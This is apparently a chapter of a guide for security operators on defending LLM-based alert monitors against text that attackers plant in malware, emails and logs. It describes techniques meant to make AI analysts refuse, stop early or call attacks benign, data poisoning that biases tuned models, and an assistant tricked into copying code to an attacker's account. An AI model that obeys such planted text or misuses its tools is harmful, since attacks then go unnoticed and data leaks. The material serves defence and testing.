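Attackers could still influence the monitor even if it perfectly separated instructions from evidence, because evidence is supposed to affect the verdict. For example, a comment in a script might describe the script as a backup tool without giving the monitor any instruction. Most such comments are true, so a monitor that ignored them all would raise more false alarms, but attackers could easily fool it if it trusted every one.

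### What an attacker may want from the monitor

Seymour lists four possible results of text planted in logs: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, denial of analysis and tool calls directed by the attacker. Attackers may also try to use up the monitor's capacity or bias its later decisions. These aims affect different stages and leave different traces.

| Attacker's aim | Stage affected | Trace a defender might see |
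|---|---|---|
| Benign verdict | Verdict | Evidence that addresses an AI system; a clean verdict that other tools contradict |
| Refusal or aborted analysis | Verdict, because none appears | Empty answers; reported errors that are missing from the monitor's own logs |
| Exhausted capacity | Parsing, context or investigation | Very long or repetitive items, cut-off input, a jump in token use |
| Misleading summary or decoy investigation | Investigation and summary | Claims with no matching tool result; searches unrelated to the alert |
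| Misuse of tools | Investigation and action | Tool calls to addresses or accounts that appear only in the evidence |
| Lasting bias | Context of later alerts, or the model itself | A run of dismissals that share one sender, user or phrase |

A benign verdict helps the attacker most when software closes the alert automatically. If a person reads every verdict, the attacker also has to fool that person, who might notice a strange sentence in the evidence.

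A refusal is just as useful to the attacker if the monitor's software treats a missing verdict as harmless. Sending every refused item to an analyst prevents this, but lets the attacker create work for analysts. At five minutes each, 300 harmless items that the monitor refuses would take analysts 25 hours. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese report on ESET's findings, mentions a related risk that attackers could steer an agent towards steps that need human approval and exploit the delay.

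A monitor can run out of capacity in several ways. A long item can fill the context window, the text a model can process at once, so the malicious part never reaches the model. A flood of alerts can exceed a product's usage limit. An agent can also get stuck in a loop. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from Google's security firm Mandiant in which a looping accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. No attacker was involved, but the case gives an idea of what a loop could cost a SOC without a spending limit.

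A misleading summary can do harm even when the verdict is right. If the monitor correctly labels an alert malicious but names the wrong machine, analysts may isolate that machine while the attacker keeps working on another. A person has to compare the summary with the tool results to catch this error.

The harm from misused tools depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. A monitor that can only search logs might send an internal name to an outside lookup service, while one that can isolate machines might take a healthy server offline. ITmedia adds that agents often call programs that unpack or decode suspicious files, and that attackers could hijack those calls to run malware.

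Mandiant's testers showed how an agent can misuse tools while staying within its permissions. By telling a company's internal AI assistant, which managed source code, that it was taking part in an authorised security test, they got it to copy sensitive code to a GitHub account they controlled. The company's list of approved sites included GitHub, so it didn't stop the transfer. The assistant wasn't a security monitor, but a monitor with similar permissions could have the same weakness.

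A monitor can acquire a lasting bias through feedback, stored memory or tuning data. For example, an analyst might mistakenly mark a phishing email as safe and save a lesson that makes the monitor dismiss similar emails for months. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tuned two small models on partly mislabelled synthetic alerts. Both models scored far better overall than the untuned versions but dismissed every real alert about one user. An operator can look for this kind of bias by changing only the user's name in an alert and checking whether the verdict changes.

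### What attackers have tried so far

Researchers' reports of text written to influence AI systems differ in how much they show. Finding the text in malware shows that someone tried to influence an AI system. A laboratory test can show that the text works on a particular model, but only a confirmed miss by a monitor in live use shows that it has helped an attacker get past a real defence.

Talos considers FRUITSHELL the first malware of this kind. It is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows machine. A comment in the script tells AI tools not to analyse the file and gives a false, harmless purpose for it. The comment has no effect when the script runs, so its only use is to influence a reader. Over the next 15 months, Talos found exactly the same comment in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

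The text spread by copying, possibly starting with an instructor in authorised attack exercises (red-teaming). Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to a named red-team instructor and found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. That text is probably the FRUITSHELL comment. Because attackers copy the text, defenders can easily search for it once it is known, but attackers also don't need any skill with LLMs to try the method.

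Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes another early case. In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal. The program contained text meant to make an AI system report that it had found no malware. It looked unfinished, and Check Point could only guess at the author's motives.

Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Both models ignored the planted instruction and continued the analysis. This result is useful, but the test was small. If each model was run only once, an instruction that works 35% of the time would still fail on both models in 42% of such tests.

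By 2026, attackers were using such texts in real intrusions. In March, Mandiant responded to attacks by UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, which broke into organisations through the software they depend on. According to Help Net Security's summary of Mandiant's report, the group used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. The summary gives no success rate, so it is evidence of a serious attempt but doesn't show that any scanner failed.

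Some attackers try to provoke a refusal instead of giving the model an order. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, June 2026) describes spyware that contained fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. ESET describes similar text in malicious Python packages, found by the security company Socket. Another company, StepSecurity, found instructions elsewhere in the same campaign to report a package as clean. In a separate incident, a JavaScript package contained one phrase repeated tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window.

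A model that is good at ignoring planted instructions may still refuse to analyse a file because of its subject matter. The refusal can come from the model's safety training or a filter run by the provider. Check Point's negative result is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would handle text about a forbidden subject.

### Gaslight and GuardBreaker

*macOS.Gaslight* (SentinelLABS, June 2026) describes a macOS backdoor that tries to deceive an AI system about the state of that system's analysis. The backdoor steals browser data, command histories and a copy of the user's keychain, where macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, linked the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

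The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text. They report expired sessions, lack of memory, full disks and repeated failures, as well as invented security warnings. The text also imitates how an AI triage tool separates evidence from instructions. SentinelLABS concluded that the messages were meant to make an agent stop early, shorten its analysis or refuse to continue. Earlier cases used a single block of text.

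An operator can check an agent's error reports against other records. If the agent reports a full disk, the machine it runs on should show one too, and a mismatch suggests that the report came from the evidence. A search for commands addressed to AI systems might miss a fake error report, because such a report doesn't need to contain a command.

SentinelLABS analysed the file statically, meaning without running it, and reported no test of the messages against an LLM monitor. When it published its analysis, none of VirusTotal's static engines had detected the malware. This doesn't show that the fake messages worked, because they targeted an LLM-based triage tool. XProtect, the malware protection built into macOS, recognised the file by its hash, a check that the messages cannot influence.

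GuardBreaker, which ESET described in August and September 2026, is much simpler. ESET found it in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script includes a comment requesting help with nuclear weapons, meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. That code downloads MATCHBOIL, a program that UAC-0099 uses to install further malware.

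The group is a serious threat. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* says that it typically targets transport and energy organisations and has passed access to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET thinks the comment suggests that the attackers expected the target's defences to use AI. In other recent attacks, the same group checked whether conventional analysis tools were running. But none of this shows that the target used an LLM scanner or that the comment stopped one. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so attackers might include one even if they think it will rarely work.

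### How to read the Talos figure

The Talos survey, published on 8 October 2026, covers 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, from four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. The methods range from simple comments to text aimed at particular LLMs, and appear in both crude and advanced malware. MANTLEMAZE also abuses faulty drivers to switch off endpoint detection and response (EDR), the software that watches individual machines for attacks. A SOC would then lose alerts from that machine as well as a correct verdict on the file, so unexpected silence from an endpoint is another sign of an attack.

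The survey shows what attackers have tried but not how common such text is. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit Talos uses to find candidate files. The toolkit searches file metadata, such as extracted text and sandbox results, with up to 24 filters, including one for text addressed to AI analysis systems. It can search very large collections because it doesn't download or run the files, but the filters are more likely to find obvious text than subtle false claims. The survey also doesn't give the number of malicious files without such text, so the 84 samples can't be converted into a rate.

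Talos reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The newsletter summary in *Making sure the checks get printed* (Cadieux, 2026) applies the 35% to the techniques in general, which makes the average technique seem more effective than the survey does. Fetterman's summary doesn't name the models or prompts behind the figure, or give the number of runs. Without those details, readers can't assume that the rate applies to a particular monitor.

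An average success rate of 35% can describe different risks. An attack text might fool each model in 35% of runs, so a second run would often give the right verdict. Or it might fool 35% of the tested models every time and never fool the others. An operator using a susceptible model would then miss the attack no matter how many times the monitor repeated the check. Results broken down by model and prompt would distinguish the two cases.

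The text also has to reach the model. A parser may drop the field that contains it, or the software may cut the file off before the text appears. Seymour tests this separately, checking first whether planted text gets through a real log system and then whether it steers the agent. If half of the texts reach the model and 35% of those succeed, the overall success rate is 17.5%. A test that gives the text directly to a model measures only the second step.

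For a rough idea of what such a rate would do to recall, let r be the monitor's normal recall, q the share of attacks that contain such text, and s the share of those attacks in which the text prevents detection that would otherwise have happened:

recall under attack = r × (1 − q × s)

Suppose normal recall is 95% and s is 35%. Recall falls to about 91.7% if one attack in ten contains the text, and to about 61.8% if every attack does. In a SOC that sees 20 attacks a day, the smaller drop might look like ordinary variation, so an operator should measure recall separately on attacks that contain such text.

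Fetterman describes the method as taking little effort but working inconsistently. It can still be worthwhile for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 88%. The attacker would still have to get past any other defences.

Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the text. Cadieux recommends treating commands addressed to analysis systems as suspicious. Legitimate files have little reason to contain such commands, although security research and test files do. A search may not recognise the text, however, even though the model must be able to read it. Gaslight's fake errors and false descriptions of a script's purpose, for example, can look like ordinary content. Fetterman therefore goes too far in arguing that the text is always detectable because it must always be plain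 text.

### No confirmed defeat of a live monitor

None of these reports documents a case in which planted text made a security monitor in live use miss an attack. They describe attempts in real malware, partial success in Talos's tests, and two failures reported by Check Point. Karlsen and Eilertsen's biased models worked only on simplified synthetic alerts, and Mandiant's testers manipulated a coding assistant rather than a security monitor.

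This is weak evidence that live monitors have resisted attacks, because analysts rarely review dismissed alerts. Researchers often find the malware in public collections, which don't record how any organisation's monitor judged it. A company that discovers its monitor missed an attack may not want to publish that. But the attempts don't show that monitors are often defeated either, because an attacker can copy a text without learning whether it works.

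To investigate a suspected case, a SOC can replay the missed item with and without the suspicious text, using the same number of runs for each. Suppose the monitor misses the attack in 7 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it. If the text had no effect, all seven misses would fall in the runs with the text only about 0.4% of the time. Five runs of each kind would often be too few, because if there were two misses, both would fall in the runs with the text 22% of the time by chance.

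This test shows that the text can change the verdict. To confirm that the text caused the live miss, the SOC also needs the original answer and proof that the text reached the model. If the parser removed the text, something else caused the miss.

### A threat-model table to fill in

A threat model lists what attackers could do to a system and where they could do it. The example below is for the imaginary monitor from configuration record 41, which judges emails that employees report. Operators can replace the entries with ones for their own monitors.

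| Source of text | Who can write it | Stage reached | Worst result | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject and body | Any sender | Context and verdict | Software closes real phishing as benign | Analysts review a random sample of dismissed emails |
| Attachments | Any sender | Parsing and context | The monitor refuses and gives no verdict | Refused emails go to an analyst |
| Pages behind links | Owner of the website, or someone who has broken into it | Investigation | The agent makes a tool call that the attacker wants | None |
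| Domain registration records | Owner of the domain | Investigation and summary | The report blames the wrong organisation | None |
| Employee's note with the report | Any employee, or someone using a stolen account | Context | A false explanation makes phishing look expected | None |
| Supplier list | Purchasing staff, using details that suppliers provide | Context | The monitor accepts an impostor as a supplier | A second person reviews new entries |
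| Saved lessons | Analysts, possibly after an attacker has misled them | Context of later emails | The monitor dismisses every similar attack | New lessons need a new record number |
| Tuning data | Whoever supplies or labels the examples | The model itself | The monitor always dismisses alerts about one user | Not applicable, because the operator does not tune the model |

The operator can most reliably start with the exact text that the model received for a few recent decisions, including tool results, and mark who could have written each passage. For example, a supplier's name in an internal database may look trustworthy, but the supplier chose it. If nobody can identify who wrote a passage, it belongs in the table as untrusted.

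For the fourth column, the operator assumes that the text fools the model and lists what the monitor's permissions would then allow. The last column should list only checks that already run and that still work if the model is fooled. A sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ignore planted instructions doesn't count, because it depends on the same model. In the example, the linked pages deserve attention first, because an outsider can write them, the agent can act on them and nothing else checks the result.

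## Design the monitor so that hostile input has less effect

An operator can limit the effect of hostile text, but can't stop outsiders from writing text that the monitor reads. Some defences act before the model sees the evidence, some check the model's answer, and others restrict what can happen after it answers. The most dependable defences still work when the text has fooled the model.

### Mark the evidence, filter it and restrict the answer

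The monitor's software marks the evidence by putting each field in its own labelled block, such as "text from the sender" or "result from the antivirus service". The system prompt states that everything inside the blocks is data. The markers should contain a new random identifier each time, so that an attacker can't write a matching marker in advance. Marking adds a few hundred tokens per item, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the contents of the blocks as data.

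The operator can also send the model less text. Leaving out a field prevents an attacker from using it to influence the model, but it also removes any evidence the field contained.

A filter searches the evidence for passages that seem to address an AI system and replaces them before the model reads them. It is fast and takes little compute, but it finds only the kinds of wording its author expected. It can also match harmless material, such as a security newsletter. Because planted text is a sign of an attack, the software should keep the original passage and stop the monitor from closing that item automatically.

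To restrict the model's output, the software accepts only verdicts from a fixed list and summaries that follow prepared templates. Attackers who plant text in the input then can't insert their own sentences into a report. But the list has to include "benign", so the model can still give that verdict to an attack, which is the error that helps the attacker most.

### How much these defences helped in one test

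In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested these three defences on GPT-4o-mini, the small 2024 model also used in Litvak's phishing tests. They generated synthetic logs and added four kinds of planted text to the malicious ones. The model had to classify each log, summarise it or recommend a response. They used 120 malicious logs for each combination of planted text, task and defence. An attack succeeded if the model called a malicious log benign, left out or played down the attack in a summary, or recommended no action.

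The table gives the average success rate over the four kinds of text, with the rate for the most successful kind in brackets.

| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommendation | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% (68%) | 38% (96%) | 21% (39%) | 26.6% |
| Marked fields | 8% (17%) | 31% (75%) | 13% (37%) | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and filter | 11% (22%) | 19% (35%) | 9% (21%) | 13.2% |
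| Marked fields and fixed output | 12% (33%) | 16% (38%) | 8% (20%) | 11.8% |

The averages understate the risk from an attacker who knows which text works. Two of the four kinds of text never succeeded in classification, which lowers the average, but an attacker can use the others. Even with fixed output, the most effective kind succeeded on a third of the logs in classification and more than a third in summaries.

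Summaries are more exposed because the model decides what to include and how strongly to phrase it. The kind of hostile text that succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries made the model omit the attack or describe it mildly. It never produced an explicit benign label, so software that only checked summaries for the word "benign" would have missed these failures.

In classification, attacks succeeded less often with marked fields alone (8%) than with either of the fuller defences, the one with the filter (11%) or the one with fixed output (12%). It is doubtful that the filter made things worse, because each average covers 480 logs and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 8% and 11% about one time in ten. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 8% and 12% only about one time in 50. That gap comes entirely from one kind of text, which succeeded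 on about 18 of 120 logs with marked fields alone and about 40 of 120 with fixed output.

Even this larger gap needs a repeat test. The logs came from templates, so many may be near-copies that succeed or fail together, which would make the effective sample smaller than it looks. A missing label could plausibly explain the gap. Pandey and Bhujang list three permitted labels in one place but explain the result as a choice between two. If the model had no "suspicious" label, it would have had to label uncertain cases "malicious" or "benign". An operator can check this by adding a "needs review" label and running the same cases again.

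The study measures attack success only on malicious logs, so it does not show whether the defences caused more false alarms. Its results also apply only to one model at one time. A simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier research predicted 92% success for a kind of text that never worked on the real model in classification tasks. Operators therefore have to test the defences on the model they run.

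### Require evidence for a benign verdict

A monitor can require the model to name the fields that support a benign verdict and quote the relevant text. Ordinary software then checks that the quotation exists and that an outsider could not have written it. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite specific fields and that it be allowed to recommend inaction only with evidence that software can check. They didn't test either measure.

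Suppose an email contains an invoice that appears to come from a supplier. If the model's only evidence is a sentence describing the invoice as routine, the software rejects the verdict because the sender wrote that sentence. If the model cites a matching entry in the supplier list and the mail system's confirmation of the sender's domain, the software accepts it. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's account would still pass this check.

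An empty search should not count as evidence that an alert is harmless. Tsegai and colleagues found that one agent dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. The agent may have searched for the wrong thing, and planted text could encourage it to do so. The software should therefore record empty and failed searches separately and treat both as gaps in the evidence.

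The improved system, which needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert, made an average of 4.8 tool calls before dismissing one and 2.3 before escalating one. It costs about $0.11 per alert, compared with less than $0.02 for the cheapest approach tested. At 10,000 alerts a day, the daily cost would be about $1,090 instead of $160. A version with two LLM roles instead of three used less than half the tokens and did about as well on a smaller sample.

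With the stricter rule, only about 12 of the 230 alerts that the system sent to analysts were false alarms. But the researchers did not test the system on hostile text, so its low miss rate may not hold when attackers write text to fool it.

### Check claims of safety separately

LLMs seem to question alarms more readily than reassurance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked 11 model configurations to look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and falsified some of the notes. False assurances that the code contained a safety check lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than the false assurances.

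Adding instructions to the prompt did not reliably solve this, as even the best instruction worked in the first tests but not on new cases. Liu and Gao then had the model check each note against the code in a separate call and showed it which notes had failed the check. One model's accuracy on cases with false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

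A SOC can use the same approach for statements such as "this is planned maintenance", although auditing code differs from judging alerts. A separate step checks the company's change calendar for the maintenance, and the monitor ignores the claim if there is no entry. The calendar has to be up to date and outside the attacker's control. A domain's registration record would be a poor source because the domain's owner supplies much of it.

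A second LLM call isn't always an independent check. In the system by Tsegai and colleagues, the same model fills every LLM role. As the judge, it overturned 31 of the 1,247 decisions it had proposed in an earlier role. It was right each time, but all 31 alerts were false alarms, so it never reversed a proposal to dismiss an attack. In a test on another set of alerts, all the LLM roles agreed to dismiss an attack because they had seen the same incomplete evidence.

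### InjectDefuser, a combined defence for phishing sites

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) combined several of these measures in a system called InjectDefuser. It marks the web page as untrusted, separates the parts of its address, and warns the model about planted instructions. It can also look up which domains belong to the brand shown on the page. It rejects model answers that don't match the required format.

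The researchers tested it on 2,000 imitation login pages with planted text. Without that text, all four models had recognised the underlying pages as phishing. The researchers counted any answer other than "phishing" as a success for the attacker, including refusals and unreadable output. This suits an automatic monitor, because each of these failures leaves the page without a correct verdict. The researchers measured false positives on 250 legitimate sites that few people visit.

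| Model | Attack success, short prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, InjectDefuser | False positives, short prompt | False positives, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

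InjectDefuser helped every model, but the choice of model mattered at least as much. Llama with the full defence failed more often than GPT-5 with the short prompt. With the defence, Gemma labelled a quarter of the legitimate sites as phishing. Longer instructions about phishing, without the other measures, made Grok easier to fool.

The 0.3% for GPT-5 is probably too optimistic for live use. Koide and colleagues also planted text in copies of 25 real phishing sites, making 225 test pages. On these pages, attack success against GPT-5 fell from 52.0% with the short prompt to 8.9% with InjectDefuser. The mix of planted text also differed, which may partly explain the higher rate. InjectDefuser's prompt mentions some of the kinds of text used in the tests, and the researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

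InjectDefuser adds little time or expense. On GPT-5, its own processing took about 3 of the 14.7 seconds per site, and its longer prompt added at least 573 tokens, or about $0.0007. Maintaining the list of legitimate domains takes more work. The experiments test the parts only together, so an operator who leaves out the list can't assume the same protection.

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for logs. In its LogInject tests, layered defences cut the attack success rate by 90.4%, though 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

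### Limit what the monitor can do

Restricting the model's tools protects the organisation even when planted text controls the model's answer. In the system by Tsegai and colleagues, the model submits each search as a structured request to an ordinary program, which checks the arguments and runs the search. The program offers only four kinds of search and a device lookup. Each round allows five tool calls and an alert can have up to three rounds, so a model stuck in a loop would stop after 15 calls.

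For lookups outside the organisation, software rather than the model can build the request from values in the alert, such as a domain or file hash. This prevents the model from adding internal information. A list of approved destinations gives less protection, as the Mandiant test with GitHub showed.

The main drawback of restricting the monitor's tools is slower containment, because a person has to approve the actions it isn't allowed to take. The restrictions also don't prevent wrong verdicts. Permission to close alerts is powerful too, so the operator can limit it to types of alert where a miss would do little damage.

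### Run conventional detectors in parallel

Signatures, fixed rules and sandboxes (isolated environments for running suspicious files) don't follow instructions in the text they examine. They should receive the original item directly and be able to alert an analyst even if the LLM classifies it as benign. If they only pass their results to the LLM, text that causes the LLM to misclassify the item can also keep their warnings from reaching the analyst.

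The LLM should also give its first verdict before it receives a clean result from another tool. Otherwise, that result might bias it towards a benign verdict, as false assurances did in Liu and Gao's tests.

If an analyst sees every item that either detector flags, and the two detectors miss attacks independently, their combined recall is

1 − (1 − recall of monitor) × (1 − recall of second detector)

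Suppose planted text lowers the monitor's recall from 95% to 62%, while a sandbox catches 60% of attacks. If the two miss attacks independently, together they would catch about 85%. If the sandbox catches only attacks that the monitor also catches, the total stays at 62%. The operator therefore needs to measure how often both miss the same attack.

The second detector can also raise false alarms. If it flags 1% of harmless items, a SOC with 9,980 harmless alerts a day would get up to 100 more false alarms a day. It can miss attacks too. Apple's XProtect recognised the Gaslight malware by its hash, but even a tiny change to a file changes its hash, so the same check would miss an altered copy.

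### A missing verdict never counts as benign

An item counts as benign only if the monitor returns a complete, valid benign verdict. If the monitor returns no verdict, or an incomplete or invalid one, the item goes to another check.

| Outcome | How the software recognises it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The provider's stop reason, or an answer with empty fields | Conventional detectors, then another tested model or an analyst |
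| Timeout | No answer within the time limit | One retry, then the next check |
| Truncated read | The software cut the item, or the model's context window filled up | The monitor reads the rest in parts, or the item goes to the next check |
| Truncated answer | The answer reached its token limit | One retry with a higher limit, then the next check |
| Malformed output | The answer does not match the schema | The software repairs a minor format error, otherwise the next check |
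| Unfinished investigation | The agent reached its limit on turns or tool calls | An analyst receives the partial findings |

Software can easily treat a refusal as a completed check. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, every successful response contains a stop reason, which can be "refusal". A refused request doesn't produce an error, so a program that tests only for errors will miss it. Agent toolkits add other stop reasons. Strands Agents, for example, has separate ones for limits on turns, total tokens and attempts to produce structured output.

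The provider can't report that text was cut before the request was sent. In configuration record 41, the message template cuts email bodies at 20,000 characters. The model may read the shortened email to the end and return a valid verdict, so the software that made the cut has to mark the item as incomplete.

Anthropic recommends retrying a refused request on a fallback model, which can help because models have different restrictions. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* once suggested that customers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try Sonnet 4. But the planted text may also make the second model refuse or return a benign verdict. A fallback model therefore needs its own tests and should not be the only second check.

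### One refused file, step by step

An employee reports an email with a script attached. The script contains a passage about a subject that the model won't discuss, much like the comment in GuardBreaker.

1. The monitor sends the script to the model. The request succeeds technically, but the stop reason is "refusal" and there is no verdict.
2. The software marks the email as "no verdict", stores the stop reason with the number of the configuration record, and moves all delivered copies into quarantine.
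3. Antivirus signatures find no match, because the file is new. The software then runs the script in a sandbox, where it contacts a two-day-old domain and downloads another program.
4. The sandbox flags the script as malicious, and an analyst receives the email with the sandbox's record of what happened.

If the sandbox had found nothing, the email would still not count as benign, because some malicious scripts stay inactive in a sandbox. A fallback model might then examine the script, but its benign verdict could close the case only with evidence that the sender didn't control, such as a hash that matches a script published by the company's own IT team. Without that evidence, an analyst would have to read the script.

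The refusal still counts as a miss in the LLM's recall, even though the monitor as a whole caught the attack. Keeping separate recall figures for the LLM and the whole monitor shows how much the operator depends on the second check. Under record 41, refused emails go straight to an analyst, so adding the sandbox and fallback model requires a new record number.

### Stop attackers from flooding the reviewers

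An attacker can exploit this rule by sending many items that the model refuses to judge. Suppose 600 such emails arrive and only one contains a working attack. Reviewing them at five minutes each would keep two analysts busy for more than three working days.

Many SOCs have no spare capacity for this. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 SANS Institute survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts.

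A second detector, such as a sandbox, can sort the queue before people see it. If the sandbox catches 60% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items, the real attack has a 60% chance of moving to the front, along with about six harmless emails. Analysts can review those seven in 35 minutes. Software can also combine emails with identical attachments and links into one case. It shouldn't combine emails just because their text is similar, since an attacker could hide the malicious file among harmless near-copies.

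Rate limits keep a flood of refused emails from taking up all of the analysts' time. The operator might allow each sender 10 refused emails an hour in the review queue, and reserve half of the analysts' time for other alerts. Emails over the limit stay in quarantine until someone can review them. If the software released or closed them without review, the attacker's flood would have succeeded. Attackers can use many sender addresses, so the queue also needs a total limit across all senders.

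These limits delay some legitimate mail. If the sandbox misses the real attack, that email waits in the queue with the harmless ones, so the operator needs to find out quickly why refusals have increased. The limits work less well for alerts from machines, because an attack already in progress continues while its alert waits. Such alerts need a separate reserve of analysts' time and a second detector that can escalate the serious ones immediately.

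### What human review can catch

Human review is often the last defence, but analysts who see a wrong verdict may accept it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 security analysts, who each judged 25 reported emails. One group saw verdicts and explanations from Microsoft's phishing agent and was told that about 95% of the agent's benign verdicts were correct. A control group worked without the agent.

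In each set, Bono changed the agent's verdict on an attack to benign and added a plausible explanation taken from a harmless email. Analysts who saw this verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. A similar situation would arise if planted text fooled the monitor and a person then checked its answer.

When the agent wrongly judged attack emails benign, analysts who saw its verdict still caught 54% of them, while automatic closure would have caught none. Bono, who works for Microsoft, nevertheless concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails that the agent judges benign. The workload is a stronger argument for his conclusion. In the earlier example, version A of the monitor dismisses about 9,780 alerts a day, with one attack among them. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 815 hours. Analysts can realistically check only a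 sample and the types of alert where a miss would be most harmful.

The trial also reports the baseline that Microsoft left out when it claimed that the agent improved accuracy by 77%. The figure is the increase in F1, from 0.53 to 0.93, when the agent made no mistakes. When Bono assumed that the agent had 80% precision and recall, analysts' recall did not differ significantly from the control group's. He writes that 80% is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, which would mean that the agent missed about one phishing email in five before its general release.

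People in other professions show the same tendency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists judged mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

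People don't always trust AI too much. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree more with a security recommendation when they thought it came from AI. This is a reason for a team to measure how its own reviewers behave, though students in an experiment don't face an analyst's daily queue.

Too little trust can also be harmful. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* notes that people with an automated aid usually perform somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone. In a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), as the share of alerts that analysts reviewed rose from 12% to 100%, false alarms fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection fell because the simulation assumes that analysts recognise 90% of attacks. Reviewers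 who see only flagged alerts can dismiss real attacks but can't find the ones the system missed, so if they review everything flagged by a system with 98.4% recall, the final recall is 0.984 × 0.90, or about 88.6%.

For a sample of dismissed alerts, the operator can hide the monitor's verdict until the analyst has given their own. Bono's results suggest that this would catch more attacks, but would also take more time and produce more false alarms. Analysts without the agent called 35% of harmless emails malicious, while analysts who saw its correct verdicts called 14% malicious. The operator can add a few known attacks to the sample to measure how many the analysts catch.

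### Would conventional defences be enough?

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued LLMs for routine work such as reports and summaries of threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. They worried that analysts would rely on the models too much and miss attacks.

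The case for this view is strong. Signatures and fixed rules cost very little per item and give repeatable answers, and an attacker can't get a benign verdict from them by putting instructions or arguments in the input. Every defence for the LLM adds work, and none of those tested removed the risk. An operator who needs conventional detectors and analysts as a backup anyway might get more protection by spending the whole budget on them.

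But conventional detectors can also be fooled, often by new attacks. Koide and colleagues note that many phishing detectors rely on fixed features or lists of known brands, so they struggle with unfamiliar brands and deceptive text whose meaning depends on context. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one conventional detector caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by a particular model. Spending more on analysts also has limits. According to Fuchs, nearly half of all alerts in many organisations go uninvestigated, so an imperfect monitor may be checking alerts that no analyst would have reviewed.

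The LLM's authority matters more than whether the SOC uses an LLM at all. If the LLM can only add alarms or move alerts up the queue, planted text can suppress the LLM's own warning but can't close an alert that another detector raised. This saves less work than automatic closure. An operator can allow automatic closure for one type of alert at a time, where the monitor has caught enough attacks containing planted text and a conventional detector catches some of the attacks it misses.

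Routine tasks such as summarizing need the same care. Summarizing was the most exposed task in Pandey and Bhujang's test, although many of the practitioners consider such work suitable for an LLM. A misleading summary can lead an analyst to overlook an attack even if the monitor cannot close the alert.

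## Build a regression suite for detection behaviour

Any of these defences can stop working when someone edits the prompt, replaces the model or updates a parser. A regression suite is a labelled set of cases that the operator runs before each such change to find any behaviour the change makes worse. It is much larger than the daily check set because it has to show which kinds of attack a new version misses.

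*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends running a fixed suite whenever the model, prompt, document search or documents change. The paper draws on one assistant for clinical research software and reports no experiment, but the advice also suits a security monitor. Every new number in the configuration record should trigger a run.

### What goes into the suite

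| Cases | Where they come from | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed past incidents | Closed investigations with a known cause | The monitor misses attacks that the organisation has really faced |
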